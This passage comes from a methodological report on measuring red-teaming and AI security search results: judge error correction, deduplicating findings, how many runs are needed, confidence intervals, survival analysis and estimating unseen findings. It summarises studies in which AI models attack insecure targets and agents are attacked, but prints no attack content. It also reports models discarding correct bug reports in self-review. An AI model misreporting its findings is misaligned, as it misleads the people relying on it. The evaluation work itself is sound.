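Testers can correct a measured rate if they know how often the judge is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of replies, estimating the judge's two error rates from it, and then solving the formula for the true rate:

a = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

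For Model 2 in the example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, which is correct. The published result should include an uncertainty interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test and the labelled sample.

Correcting one model's results with error rates measured on another model's labelled replies can make the estimate less accurate. Applying Model 1's error rates to Model 2 would give (0.60 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.73, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.60.

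*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem with real judges that marked exam answers. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident result that ranked the wrong one higher. A gap close to zero is also a useful warning sign, because the formula divides by the gap and the corrections become very unstable.

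The formula corrects the share of replies that are unsafe, so it is of little use for a discovery rate. In the search with 200 candidates, 87% of runs produce a false alarm, so the gap at the level of whole runs is at most 0.13. A corrected average also can't show which findings in the table are false, so someone has to check them directly.

### Confirming each finding

A reasonable procedure has three steps: fresh replies, a second judge and a human reader.

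The tester first resends the saved prompt in new conversations, perhaps 20 times. If the original verdict was a one-off error by a judge with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of two or more flags among 20 fresh replies is below 2%. Resending the prompt won't catch a judge that consistently misreads a certain kind of reply. It can also fail to reproduce a real problem, since a prompt with a replay rate of 5% gets two or more unsafe replies out of 20 only about a quarter of the time. The tester shouldn't delete a finding just because it failed to recur, as the original reply may still have been unsafe.

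Next, the original reply and the fresh ones go to a second judge that was not used in the search, so the attacker could not adapt to its particular weaknesses. This judge should preferably be a different model from the first, and the tester should check it on some flagged replies that people have already labelled.

Finally, a person reads at least one example of every distinct finding before it gets a row in the table. This is usually feasible, because a search may flag thousands of replies but produce only a few dozen distinct findings. The person should also read a random sample of the other flagged replies to estimate how many of the runs counted for each finding were counted correctly. They should read a sample of unflagged replies too, to estimate how many unsafe replies the judge missed.

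*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If one flagged reply in five is genuine and the errors are independent, ten flagged replies will include at least one genuine one 89% of the time. The extra replies help only if someone reads them, and ten replies that the judge wrongly flagged for the same reason are no more useful than one.

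Confirmation can also discard real findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had AI agents scan about 150 files of a real program for security flaws and ordinary bugs. Each model reviewed its own reports before anyone else saw them. In 24 of these scans, the models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and later checks found that 680 of the rejected reports were correct.

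The real loss was smaller than that suggests, because many rejected reports duplicated ones the model had kept. Counting each problem once per scan, the models kept 3,979 real problems and threw away 455, or about 10%. The share kept ranged from 77% for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that version of DeepSeek found a bug in half its scans and its self-review discarded the bug at the model's average rate, the table would show about 39% instead of 50%. The confirmation procedure is therefore part of the configuration and should be the same for every search in a comparison.

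Galea Curmi and Wilde also grade the evidence for each finding on a six-level scale. The lowest level is a model's unchecked report. Higher levels require a review by a different model, then a test program that triggers the bug, and then proof that the test program no longer triggers the bug once it is fixed. The highest level requires confirmation by the software's maintainers or an official vulnerability record. A red-teaming report could use a similar scale, so that readers can tell a reply flagged once by a single judge from one that two people have read.

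### Matching crashes in programs

Once a finding is confirmed, the tester has to work out which other runs found it too. This is hard even for programs, as the overstated crash counts in early fuzzing papers showed. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) compares several automatic methods on more than 300,000 crashing inputs whose causes were already known. One method groups crashes that have identical stack traces (lists of the functions active when the program crashed). Another compares which pieces of code the program executed. The paper's own method, also called GPTrace, uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers.

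| Program | Actual bugs | Groups by stack trace | Groups by executed code | Groups by embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xmllint | 8 | 825 | 1 | 22 |
| A test program for libxml2 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| char2svg | 6 | 67 | 2 | 8 |

Grouping by stack trace split one bug into many groups, which would make a bug found in every run look like dozens of rare ones. Comparing executed code merged different bugs, so runs that found different bugs would appear to agree.

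Herter and colleagues measure these errors separately. *Purity* is the share of crashing inputs that trigger the most common bug in their group, so it falls when a method merges different bugs. *Inverse purity* is the share of inputs in the largest group for their bug, so it falls when a method splits one bug into several groups. Averaged over 14 programs, grouping by stack trace scored 98% for purity and 69% for inverse purity, while grouping by embedding scored 98% and 94%.

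Both measures count inputs, which can be misleading when one bug causes most of the crashes. On xmllint, putting all eight bugs into a single group scored 75% on a measure that combines the two, while GPTrace's 22 groups scored 68%. One bug caused 79% of the inputs, so failing to separate the other seven hardly affected the score. A table of discovery rates based on that single group would have one row instead of eight.

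GPTrace also favours fewer groups when several groupings look about equally good. Herter and colleagues reason that a bug hidden inside another bug's group will probably turn up again after developers fix the first one. That makes sense for a team that alternates between fuzzing and fixing. A study of discovery rates has no later round of fixing, so it should usually split doubtful groups and then check by hand which ones to merge.

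### Matching unsafe behaviours

Retraining a language model changes too many behaviours at once to show which failures belong together, as fixing a bug does for crashes. Testers have four main substitutes:

| Method | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attack goal or policy category | Simple, and easy for others to repeat | Puts unrelated failures together |
| Embedding clusters | Cheap for thousands of replies | Similar wording can hide different failures, and the result depends on a distance threshold |
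| A model's verdict on each pair | Can take meaning and context into account | May match A with B and B with C, but not A with C |
| Written description of each behaviour | People can check and dispute it | Takes work, and new behaviours need new descriptions |

Written descriptions are probably the best choice for the main table. They turn matching into a yes-or-no question about each run, such as "Did the model tell the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine?" The tester can measure a judge's errors on that question as on any other. When a run produces a new behaviour, the tester writes another description and checks all the earlier runs against it.

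In this invented example, five runs search for dangerous medical advice, and the tester groups the results at three levels of detail:

| Level | Finding | Runs that found it | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Dangerous medical advice | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.8 |
| Behaviour | Says to stop a prescribed medicine | 1, 4 | 0.4 |
| Behaviour | Discourages a visit to hospital | 1, 5 | 0.4 |
| Behaviour | Recommends an excessive dose | 2 | 0.2 |
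| Exact case | Says to stop a blood thinner | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exact case | Says to stop an antidepressant | 4 | 0.2 |

Splitting the other two behaviours into exact cases would also give rates of 0.2. The same replies can therefore support saying that the search finds the problem in 80% of runs or that every finding is a one-off. Readers who see only the category may think that one repair will fix everything, while those who see only the exact cases may dismiss a persistent problem as a series of flukes.

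The same thing happens in real experiments. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes repeated attempts by AI models to break into the same deliberately insecure system. GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, fully succeeded in 56% of its runs. But 98 of its 100 attack paths were unique, so if each path counted as a finding, nearly all would have a discovery rate of 1%.

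In a test of attacks on AI agents, *AutoRedClaw* (2026) sorted successful attacks by nine kinds of risk and 12 attack strategies. In both settings tested, the first 500 successes covered every risk and every strategy. However, they covered more than 95 of the 108 possible pairings of risk and strategy in one setting and only a little more than 65 in the other. Counting only the risks covered would show no difference between the two settings.

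Testers should choose the grouping rule before the runs, because afterwards they could pick whichever level makes their tool look best. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 "unique" vulnerabilities in six categories, against 23 for the best rival method. Experts checked a sample for false positives, but the paper doesn't state a rule for duplicates, so readers can't tell whether the 24 extra vulnerabilities are different problems or variations on a few.

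*Dynasto* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, offers a good example of how to match findings. It describes a tool that searches for driving situations in which an automated car fails. The tool treats two failures as duplicates if their similarity score passes a threshold, which its developers set using about 100 situations that people had sorted by hand. It then groups the remaining failures by their sequence of events. For example, two cases in which another car cuts in at slightly different positions can count as separate failures but belong to the same failure mode.

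Red-teamers could similarly sort about 100 flagged replies from a pilot search by hand, adjust the rule until it agrees with that sorting, and then freeze it, including any model, instructions and threshold it uses. Whoever applies the rule to the real results shouldn't know which run or tool each reply came from. The report should give discovery rates for the specific behaviours and the broader categories.

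### How much two runs agree

The *Jaccard index* measures how similar the findings of two runs are. It is the number of findings that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in at least one. It equals 1 if all findings appear in both runs and 0 if none do.

Galea Curmi and Wilde calculated it for 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, each of which scanned the program twice. The flaws in the program were not public at the time, so the models couldn't simply recall published reports of them. The index for confirmed security flaws ranged from 0.35 to 0.83:

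| Model | Flaws in first scan | Flaws in second scan | In both | Jaccard index | Average share found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 0.35 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 64 | 31 | 0.46 | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 0.51 | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 0.83 | 90% |

The last column shows the number of flaws found in both scans divided by the average number per scan. It is easier to interpret than the index, which can make the agreement between scans seem worse than it is. An index of 0.51 for GLM-5.3 means that about two-thirds of the flaws from one scan also appeared in the other.

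Two scans can have a high index and still miss most of the flaws. Gemma's second scan found every flaw its first had, but together they found only 23 of the 265 flaws that the models found between them. GLM-5.3's two scans found 160.

The index also falls when one run finds more than the other. Claude Opus 4.8's second scan found 31 of the 35 flaws from its first, but it also found so many others that the index was only 0.46. The two scans also used different effort settings, so they weren't repeats of one configuration.

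Matching errors can lower the index too. Suppose two runs find ten flaws each and share eight of them, for an index of 8/12, or 0.67. If the tester fails to match two of the shared flaws across the runs, the index drops to 6/14, or 0.43. Galea Curmi and Wilde call matching the hardest part of scaling up their study. They split reports that described several problems, had a model compare each report with similar earlier ones, and audited the whole list for wrong merges and splits. With less careful matching, the models would probably have looked less consistent.

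In a benchmark by Tal and colleagues at the security vendor Snyk, Claude models were consistent on flaws from Snyk's list, but 80 of their 161 reports outside that list appeared in only one of five runs. The matching rule may also explain part of this difference.

A report matched a flaw on the list if it named the right type, but two extra reports counted as the same only if the type, file and line number all agreed. If a model reported a missing limit on uploads at line 40 in one run and at line 52 in the next, that would count as two unstable reports. Regrouping the extra reports by type alone would show how much of the difference between the two groups remains.

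Three of the five model settings produced 79 of the 80 one-off reports. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort had only five extra reports, all of which appeared in at least two runs.

In another of Snyk's test programs, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection that was missing from Snyk's list but was probably real, because the code inserted a user's input directly into a database command. This report had the same discovery rate as the false SQL injection that all 25 runs reported, so telling the two apart required reading the code.

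## Choosing the number of runs and stating the uncertainty

If a behaviour is found in one run of five, its estimated discovery rate is 20%, but the true rate could easily be 5% or 50%. More runs would narrow that range, and how many are worth doing depends on what the tester wants to learn.

### Planning the number of runs

If each run has probability p of finding a behaviour, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

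n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

It usually takes more runs to show that two configurations have different discovery rates. For rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of runs per configuration is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

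| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| See a behaviour with a rate of 0.3 at least once | 9 |
| See a behaviour with a rate of 0.1 at least once | 29 |
| See a behaviour with a rate of 0.05 at least once | 59 |
| Tell a rate of 0.3 from 0.6 | About 40 per configuration |
| Tell a rate of 0.3 from 0.4 | About 350 per configuration |

*My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) uses Fisher's exact test for "found or not found" results. The test calculates how often chance alone would split the discoveries at least as unevenly as observed. It is cautious with small samples, and using it raises the number of runs needed from 40 to nearly 50.

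The first three rows apply to one behaviour at a time. If a target has 20 behaviours, each with a rate of 0.1, then 29 runs have only a 38% chance of finding all of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes 57 runs.

Rates well below 0.1 occur in practice. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, tested fuzzers that aim at one chosen place in a program. One of them, Beacon, triggered one bug in six of 160 runs, each up to 24 hours long. A researcher who had done only 20 of those runs would have missed the bug nearly half the time.

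Testers should fix the number of runs before they look at the results. If they check for significance at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they see it, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

### Intervals around a discovery rate

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If one run in five finds the behaviour, the lower end of the exact interval is the rate at which five runs would produce at least one discovery 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)<sup>5</sup> = 0.025 gives about 0.5%. The upper end is the rate at which five runs would produce at most one discovery 2.5% of the time, which is about 72%.

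| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 run of 5 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 2 of 10 | 2.5% to 56% |
| 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% |
| 6 of 30 | 8% to 39% |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs. Some papers use the Wilson interval instead of the exact one. It is somewhat narrower (4% to 62% for one run of five). The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, while Wilson's does so about 95% of the time on average. Either is fine if the report names it.

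Both methods assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* shows how a change in conditions can make an interval misleading. It describes 100 attempts by each of four models to break into the same system. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, completed a particular attack in 84% of its first 50 runs but only 54% of its last 50. The probable cause was an overload on Anthropic's servers, which cut 39 runs short. The exact interval from the first half is 71% to 93%, which excludes the rate in the second half. An earlier draft of the paper wrongly described the server errors as refusals by the model.

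### Comparing two configurations

With five runs per configuration, Fisher's test can give a significant result for a bug only if one configuration finds it in at least four more runs than the other, such as five against one. In Park and Yun's table of rediscovered V8 bugs, the largest gap between the four-stage and one-stage pipelines at high effort is three runs, so no single row is good evidence that one pipeline finds that bug more often.

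Pairing the results by bug gives a narrower interval from the same data. Some bugs are easy for both pipelines and some are hard for both, which adds a lot of variation unrelated to the choice of pipeline. Subtracting one pipeline's count from the other's for each bug removes much of this variation. Over the 21 bugs, the four-stage pipeline leads by an average of a third of a run out of five, or 6.7 percentage points. The spread of the 21 differences gives a 95% interval from 7 points behind to 21 points ahead. Treating the two columns as unrelated would widen the interval to between 12 points behind and 25 points ahead.

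So pairing makes the interval about a quarter narrower without extra runs, although it still doesn't show which pipeline is better. The calculation treats the bugs as independent, which is doubtful for bugs from the same seed. Red-teamers can pair by behaviour or attack goal in the same way.

Testing every row separately also makes false alarms more likely. With 21 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one could be as high as 66%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each row would need a p-value below 0.24%. With five runs per configuration, no row could pass, because even a behaviour found in all five runs of one configuration and none of the other's gives a p-value of 0.8%. With six runs per configuration, a six-to-zero split would just pass.

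Holm's method, which the 400-run study uses, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/21, the next smallest with 5%/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It is often better to choose one main comparison in advance, such as the average paired difference, and present the individual rows as description.

### Letting the rates differ between behaviours

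Treating all behaviours as equally hard to find is clearly wrong for the V8 bugs, but estimating each bug's rate only from its own five runs gives extreme results, such as 100% for a bug found in all five and zero for one found in none.

A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that the rates follow some overall distribution, estimates that distribution from all the bugs together, and then adjusts it for each bug's own count. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Matching its mean and spread to the four-stage, high-effort counts gives these estimates:

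| Runs that found the bug | Raw rate | Estimate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 8% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 81% |

The model also changes the forecast for further runs. Six of the 21 bugs never appeared in those five runs. If every bug had the average rate of 0.305, another 15 runs would almost certainly find all six, whereas the model predicts about three. This forecast is rough because 21 counts are too few to determine the curve precisely, especially near zero, but it is still much more believable than the one that assumes equal rates.

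### Time to the first discovery

Two attackers may both find a behaviour in 90% of their runs, one after about ten queries and the other after 400. To show this difference, a tester can record when each run first found the behaviour. For searches of a language model, queries or dollars are usually better units than minutes, which depend on how busy the server is.

Some runs end without finding the unsafe behaviour, so the discovery time for those runs is known only to be longer than the run. Statisticians call such observations censored, and survival analysis is the set of methods for handling them.

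Suppose five runs have a budget of 100 queries. Three find the behaviour, at queries 10, 20 and 40. A fourth stops at query 30 because the server fails, and the fifth uses all 100 queries without success. Averaging the three successes gives 23 queries, which makes the search look too fast. The Kaplan-Meier method, which the Magma benchmark uses for fuzzers, works through the runs in order:

| Query | Event | Runs still searching beforehand | Chance the behaviour is still undiscovered |
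|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Discovery | 5 | 80% |
| 20 | Discovery | 4 | 60% |
| 30 | Server failure | 3 | 60% |
| 40 | Discovery | 2 | 30% |
| 100 | Budget ends | 1 | 30% |

The estimated discovery rate at 100 queries is therefore 70%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give 60%, and leaving it out would give 75%. The method works only if the interruption was unrelated to the run's chances of success. A server failure usually meets this condition, but a refusal by the attacker model doesn't, because it is one way the search can fail.

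Kim and colleagues found that the choice of method for comparing fuzzers can change the conclusion. They ran each of five fuzzers 160 times on each of 12 known bugs, which took about 30 years of processor time. On one bug, DAFL took a median of 703 seconds to trigger the bug and AFLGo took 1,066. But DAFL failed to trigger it within 24 hours in 17 of its 160 runs, while AFLGo failed in only one.

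Kim and colleagues first recorded the time for every failed run as 24 hours and applied the Mann-Whitney U test, which gave p = 0.014 in DAFL's favour. They then used the log-rank test from survival analysis. At each discovery, this test compares each fuzzer's actual number of discoveries with the number expected if every run still searching had been equally likely to make it. It gave a p-value above 0.5, far from significant. They conclude that researchers should use the Mann-Whitney test only when every run succeeds.

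That rule seems too strict when all runs have the same time limit, because the test uses only the order of the results and the failed runs do belong last. The two tests probably disagree because DAFL is usually faster but more likely to fail completely. The log-rank test gives more weight to late differences, where AFLGo does better, so DAFL's early lead and later failures roughly cancel out. Its high p-value doesn't show that the fuzzers are equally good, since AFLGo's higher discovery rate at 24 hours (159 of 160 runs, against DAFL's 143) is highly significant.

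For this bug, DAFL is the better choice for a quick check and AFLGo for a day-long run. Kim and colleagues recommend plotting every run's discovery time in order, which shows both advantages. When runs stop at different points, for example because a server fails, they are hard to analyse properly without survival methods.

The comparison should also include preparation time. For another bug, AFLGo and Beacon had similar median times of 226 and 248 seconds. When Kim and colleagues added the time each fuzzer spent analysing the program beforehand, the totals were 429 and 4,881 seconds.

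### Why studies disagree about the number of runs

Fuzzing researchers have tested how many runs are enough, with very different results. Paaßen and colleagues compared eight fuzzers and fuzzer settings on 42 small programs, each with one known bug. AFL and FairFuzz were clearly ahead of AFLFast after ten runs, but all three were level after 30. Paaßen and colleagues concluded that researchers short of computing time should choose more runs over longer ones.

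Part of that change may come from their scoring system, which ranks fuzzers by significance tests. With more runs, smaller differences become statistically significant, so the ranking can change even if measured performance barely does. The ranking also depended on which programs were tested. Some fuzzers changed order when Paaßen and colleagues used random sets of 35 of the 42 programs, and extra runs on the same programs would not fix that.

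The most discouraging results come from *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues. They examined nine FuzzBench experiments from 2021 that had compared the same 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, normally with 20 runs each. They ranked the fuzzers by median code coverage, and the ranking was the same in all nine experiments for only one of the 22 programs. In one case, the second-best fuzzer came ninth when the experiment was repeated.

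They also derived a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a given improvement:

n ≈ 1.80 / [Φ(P / (√2 × CV)) − ½]²

P is the percentage improvement, CV is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 1.80 corresponds to a one-sided 5% significance level and 95% power. If the CV is 5%, detecting a 5% improvement takes about 27 runs of each fuzzer, and a 2% improvement takes about 145.

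By this kind of calculation, 20 runs were enough to tell the two fuzzers apart in 55% of the pairs examined. For about 15%, even the combined data from all nine experiments, usually more than 100 runs per fuzzer, was not enough. Telling AFL from its variant AFLSmart on one OpenSSL test would take about 14,000 runs, but the two perform equally well there in practice, so there is no need to find out which is better.

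Zhang and colleagues suggest doing a few pilot runs and then concentrating on programs that clearly distinguish the fuzzers, rather than doing thousands of runs. This saves money, but a benchmark chosen that way will exaggerate how much fuzzers differ on ordinary software.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* recommends at least 30 runs per combination of model and target, which gives roughly 80% power to detect a large difference, such as success rates of 75% and 35%. For medium-sized differences, the paper recommends closer to 100 runs. Thirty runs would give only about a two-thirds chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 60%.

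Xu and colleagues found that cutting the number of runs from 20 to five changed the scores slightly on some programs but didn't change their conclusions about which fuzzers performed better. If the five runs were among the original 20, some of that agreement was inevitable.

The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Xu and colleagues measure the share of all executed inputs that trigger a bug, averaged over whole runs, so each result summarises very many executions. A discovery rate is calculated from a single yes or no per run.

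In the V8 data, the four-stage pipeline's discovery rate at high effort averaged 30.5% over the 21 bugs, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 38% for those particular bugs. Five runs were enough to estimate that average fairly well, but for any bug found in just one of the five, the 95% interval for that bug's discovery rate is 0.5% to 72%.

The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the differences. Five runs may be enough to distinguish a good fuzzer from a terrible one, while distinguishing two versions of AFL may take thousands. A full ranking is harder to establish than a single comparison, because it changes if even one close pair swaps order.

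Thirty runs of the main configuration seems a reasonable minimum for a red-teaming report that gives a separate rate for each behaviour, though the interval around a rate near 50% would still extend about 18 percentage points either way. A team that can do only five runs can still usefully publish the average and the individual counts, but it shouldn't rank behaviours by those counts.

### Ten scans of the same library

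BugStone-E2E, the tool in *The History Is the Detector*, turns fixes for past vulnerabilities into rules, uses the rules to find suspicious places in a program, and has a language model judge each place. In each of the ten scans of the image library Pillow, the small OpenAI model gpt-5-mini judged the same 8,115 places.

Each scan reported 125 to 147 places as bugs. Of the 243 different places reported overall, 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. Averaged over all possible choices of scans, the list grew like this:

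| Number of scans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different places reported | 134 | 166 | 184 | 208 | 243 |

On average, each of the ten scans reported 5.5 of the 55 one-off places, which no other scan reported. Any of the scans could have come last, so the tenth added about 5.5 new places on average, and an eleventh would probably add slightly fewer.

Nearly all the variation came from the model giving different verdicts on the same code. The model judged the places in small batches, each from a single file, and verdicts in the same batch tended to change together. The 509 places where the verdict switched between "bug" and "false alarm" were in only 153 of the 1,345 batches. The scans therefore contain less independent information than 243 separate places would suggest.

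A single scan gave some indication of which reports would recur. Places that the model judged to be a bug more than once within a scan appeared in all ten scans 73% of the time, compared with 16% for places it judged to be a bug only once.

### Estimating what no run has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest several times and want to know how many species they have missed. One method, Chao2, uses the number of species that appeared in exactly one survey and the number that appeared in exactly two. If many species appeared in only one survey and few appeared in two, the ecologists probably missed many more.

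Let m be the number of runs, and let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the numbers of findings that appeared in zero, one and two runs. Suppose for the moment that all findings have the same discovery rate p. On average, the binomial formula then gives

f₁ / f₀ = m × p / (1 − p)

f₂ / f₁ = (m − 1) / 2 × p / (1 − p)

Dividing one equation by the other removes the unknown p and leaves

f₀ = (m − 1) / m × f₁² / (2f₂)

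Adding f₀ to the number of findings already seen gives the Chao2 estimate of the total. When the rates differ, the true number of unseen findings is on average at least as large as the formula gives. Findings with rates close to zero barely affect f₁ or f₂, so the estimate is best read as an approximate minimum.

For Pillow, *The History Is the Detector* reports a Chao2 estimate of about 302 places, so the 243 found in ten scans are around 80% of the estimated total. This total implies that about 23 places appeared in exactly two scans, since 55 appeared in exactly one and 243 + 0.9 × 55² / (2 × 23) ≈ 302. The usual formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% interval of roughly 270 to 360, but the real uncertainty is greater because verdicts within a batch tend to change together.

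The estimate requires independent runs, a fixed set of possible findings, and a constant discovery rate for each one. It also depends on matching and confirming findings correctly, because one-off errors add to f₁, which the formula squares. If 20 of the 55 one-off places were random false alarms, removing them would cut the estimated number of unseen places from 59 to 24. In red-teaming, failing to match a single behaviour across runs could inflate the estimate in the same way.

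The V8 reruns offer a rare chance to check the method, because they counted only 21 bugs. No pipeline could have more than 21 to find. For small samples, statisticians often use a bias-corrected version that replaces f₁² / (2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)). Both versions are applied here to the high-effort results in Park and Yun's table:

| Pipeline | Bugs seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Classic estimate | Bias-corrected estimate |
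|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stage | 15 | 8 | 2 | 27.8 | 22.5 |
| Three-stage | 8 | 5 | 1 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| One-stage | 13 | 8 | 0 | Impossible (division by zero) | 35.4 |

For the four-stage pipeline, the corrected estimate of 22.5 is close to 21, but the other two rows suggest that this was partly luck. The one-stage estimate is far too high, even though the method is supposed to give a minimum on average. The three-stage estimate of 12 may be too low, or that pipeline may be unable to find some of the 21 bugs.

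With so few bugs, adding or removing one from the "seen twice" count changes the estimate greatly. If the four-stage pipeline had found only one bug twice, rather than two bugs, with everything else the same, its classic estimate would have been 40.6. Chao2 is therefore of little use after five runs and a dozen findings. It is more trustworthy for Pillow, which had twice as many runs and far more findings.

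### Many cheap runs or one expensive run

The Pillow experiment also included single scans by six other models, which judged the same 8,115 places. These are the costs for gpt-5-mini and three of the six:

| Model | Scans | Cost | Different places reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 1 | $161 | 134 |
| gpt-5-mini | 5 | About $805 | 208 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | $71 | 125 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | $869 | 121 |
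| GPT-5.5 | 1 | $900 | 127 |

Five scans by the small model, gpt-5-mini, cost less than one by GPT-5.5 and reported many more places. One gpt-5-mini scan included 78% of the places GPT-5.5 reported, about the same as the 79% overlap between two gpt-5-mini scans. Together, all ten gpt-5-mini scans included 97% to 99% of the places reported by each of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

For this task, repeating a cheap model was a better way to get a long list. The experiment stopped before anyone ran code to confirm the reports, so it is unknown whether the list contained more real bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight places for $330. It may have missed most of the bugs or correctly rejected the other places.

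The result also depends on BugStone-E2E giving the model small, well-defined questions, because repeating a cheap search helps only if each run has a reasonable chance of success. AFuzz gives its agents a much more open-ended job, and weaker models were nearly useless at it. When Park and Yun replaced Claude with the open model Gemma 4, it found no bugs in 100 seeds, often because it failed to call its tools correctly. GLM-5.1, another open model, found one bug in 27 seeds.

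### Findings that repetition cannot reach

The estimate of 302 covers only places that BugStone-E2E can report. Of the 21 vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers later disclosed, 16 never reached the model, eight of them because the tool had no rule for that type of flaw. The ten scans reported four of the other five.

So the ten scans had found about 80% of what this tool could report, but only 19% of those 21 vulnerabilities. Red-teaming searches have similar limits. An attacker that only sends single messages cannot find a failure that needs a long conversation, whether it runs five times or 500.

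A different search design can find some flaws that repeated runs miss. In another test, BugStone-E2E and three other AI security tools scanned an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL that contained 64 known flaws, which its developers later fixed. BugStone-E2E found 35 of them across two scans with different models. The other three tools together found eight more, and no tool found the remaining 21. Four of those 21 were in file types that none of the tools could read.

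Further BugStone-E2E scans might also have found some of those eight flaws, so the test doesn't prove that variety beats repetition. But a tester can use the findings that appeared in only one run to judge when more runs will add little. At that point, a second tool or a different kind of attacker is probably a better use of the money.

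## What a search that finds nothing shows

If none of 30 runs finds a behaviour, the estimated discovery rate is zero, but the true rate could still be almost 10%. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, the chance that all n runs miss a behaviour with discovery rate p, to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Runs, all empty | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
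|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the discovery rate | 45% | 26% | 14% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

For about 30 runs or more, 3/n is a good approximation. The exact two-sided interval gives a slightly higher limit, such as 52% for five runs, because half of the 5% goes to the lower end.

The limit applies to one named behaviour under one configuration. A table of findings has no row for a behaviour that no run found, so testers need to list the behaviours they are looking for before they start.

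### Why the limit doesn't cover ordinary use

The upper limit does not directly measure how often users will encounter the behaviour. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice only in long conversations in Portuguese, and the search sends single messages in English. A thousand runs that found nothing would put the upper limit on the discovery rate at 0.3%, even if the assistant gave dangerous advice in every long Portuguese conversation.

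Kaur argues more generally that a clean result puts an upper limit on the rate of harm only for inputs like those in the test. Without an assumption linking the test to real use, the rate in use could be anything. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the average was 0.19 among the test requests and 0.055 between the test requests and the users' messages. Those users were mostly doing ordinary things, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test requests resemble real attacks.

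Testing on conversations that resemble real use avoids much of this problem. OpenAI does this in its "deployment simulation", but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the method can't measure behaviours that are too rare.

### How far an empty run should change the odds

An empty search can still be good evidence about the model. Kaur's argument compares two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that a run reports the behaviour if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it reports the behaviour if the model is acceptable. After n independent empty runs,

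odds of "unsafe" afterwards = odds beforehand × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]<sup>n</sup>

Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. Here are Kaur's examples, starting from even odds:

| q₁ | q₀ | Empty runs | Odds of "unsafe" afterwards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 1 to 7.6 | 2.92 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 to 1 | None |

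All three searches succeed in 90% of runs against an unsafe model, so their success rates would look the same in a paper. But the last search also reports the behaviour in 90% of runs against acceptable models. It finds nothing in 10% of runs whether the model is unsafe or acceptable, so finding nothing doesn't help show which kind the model is.

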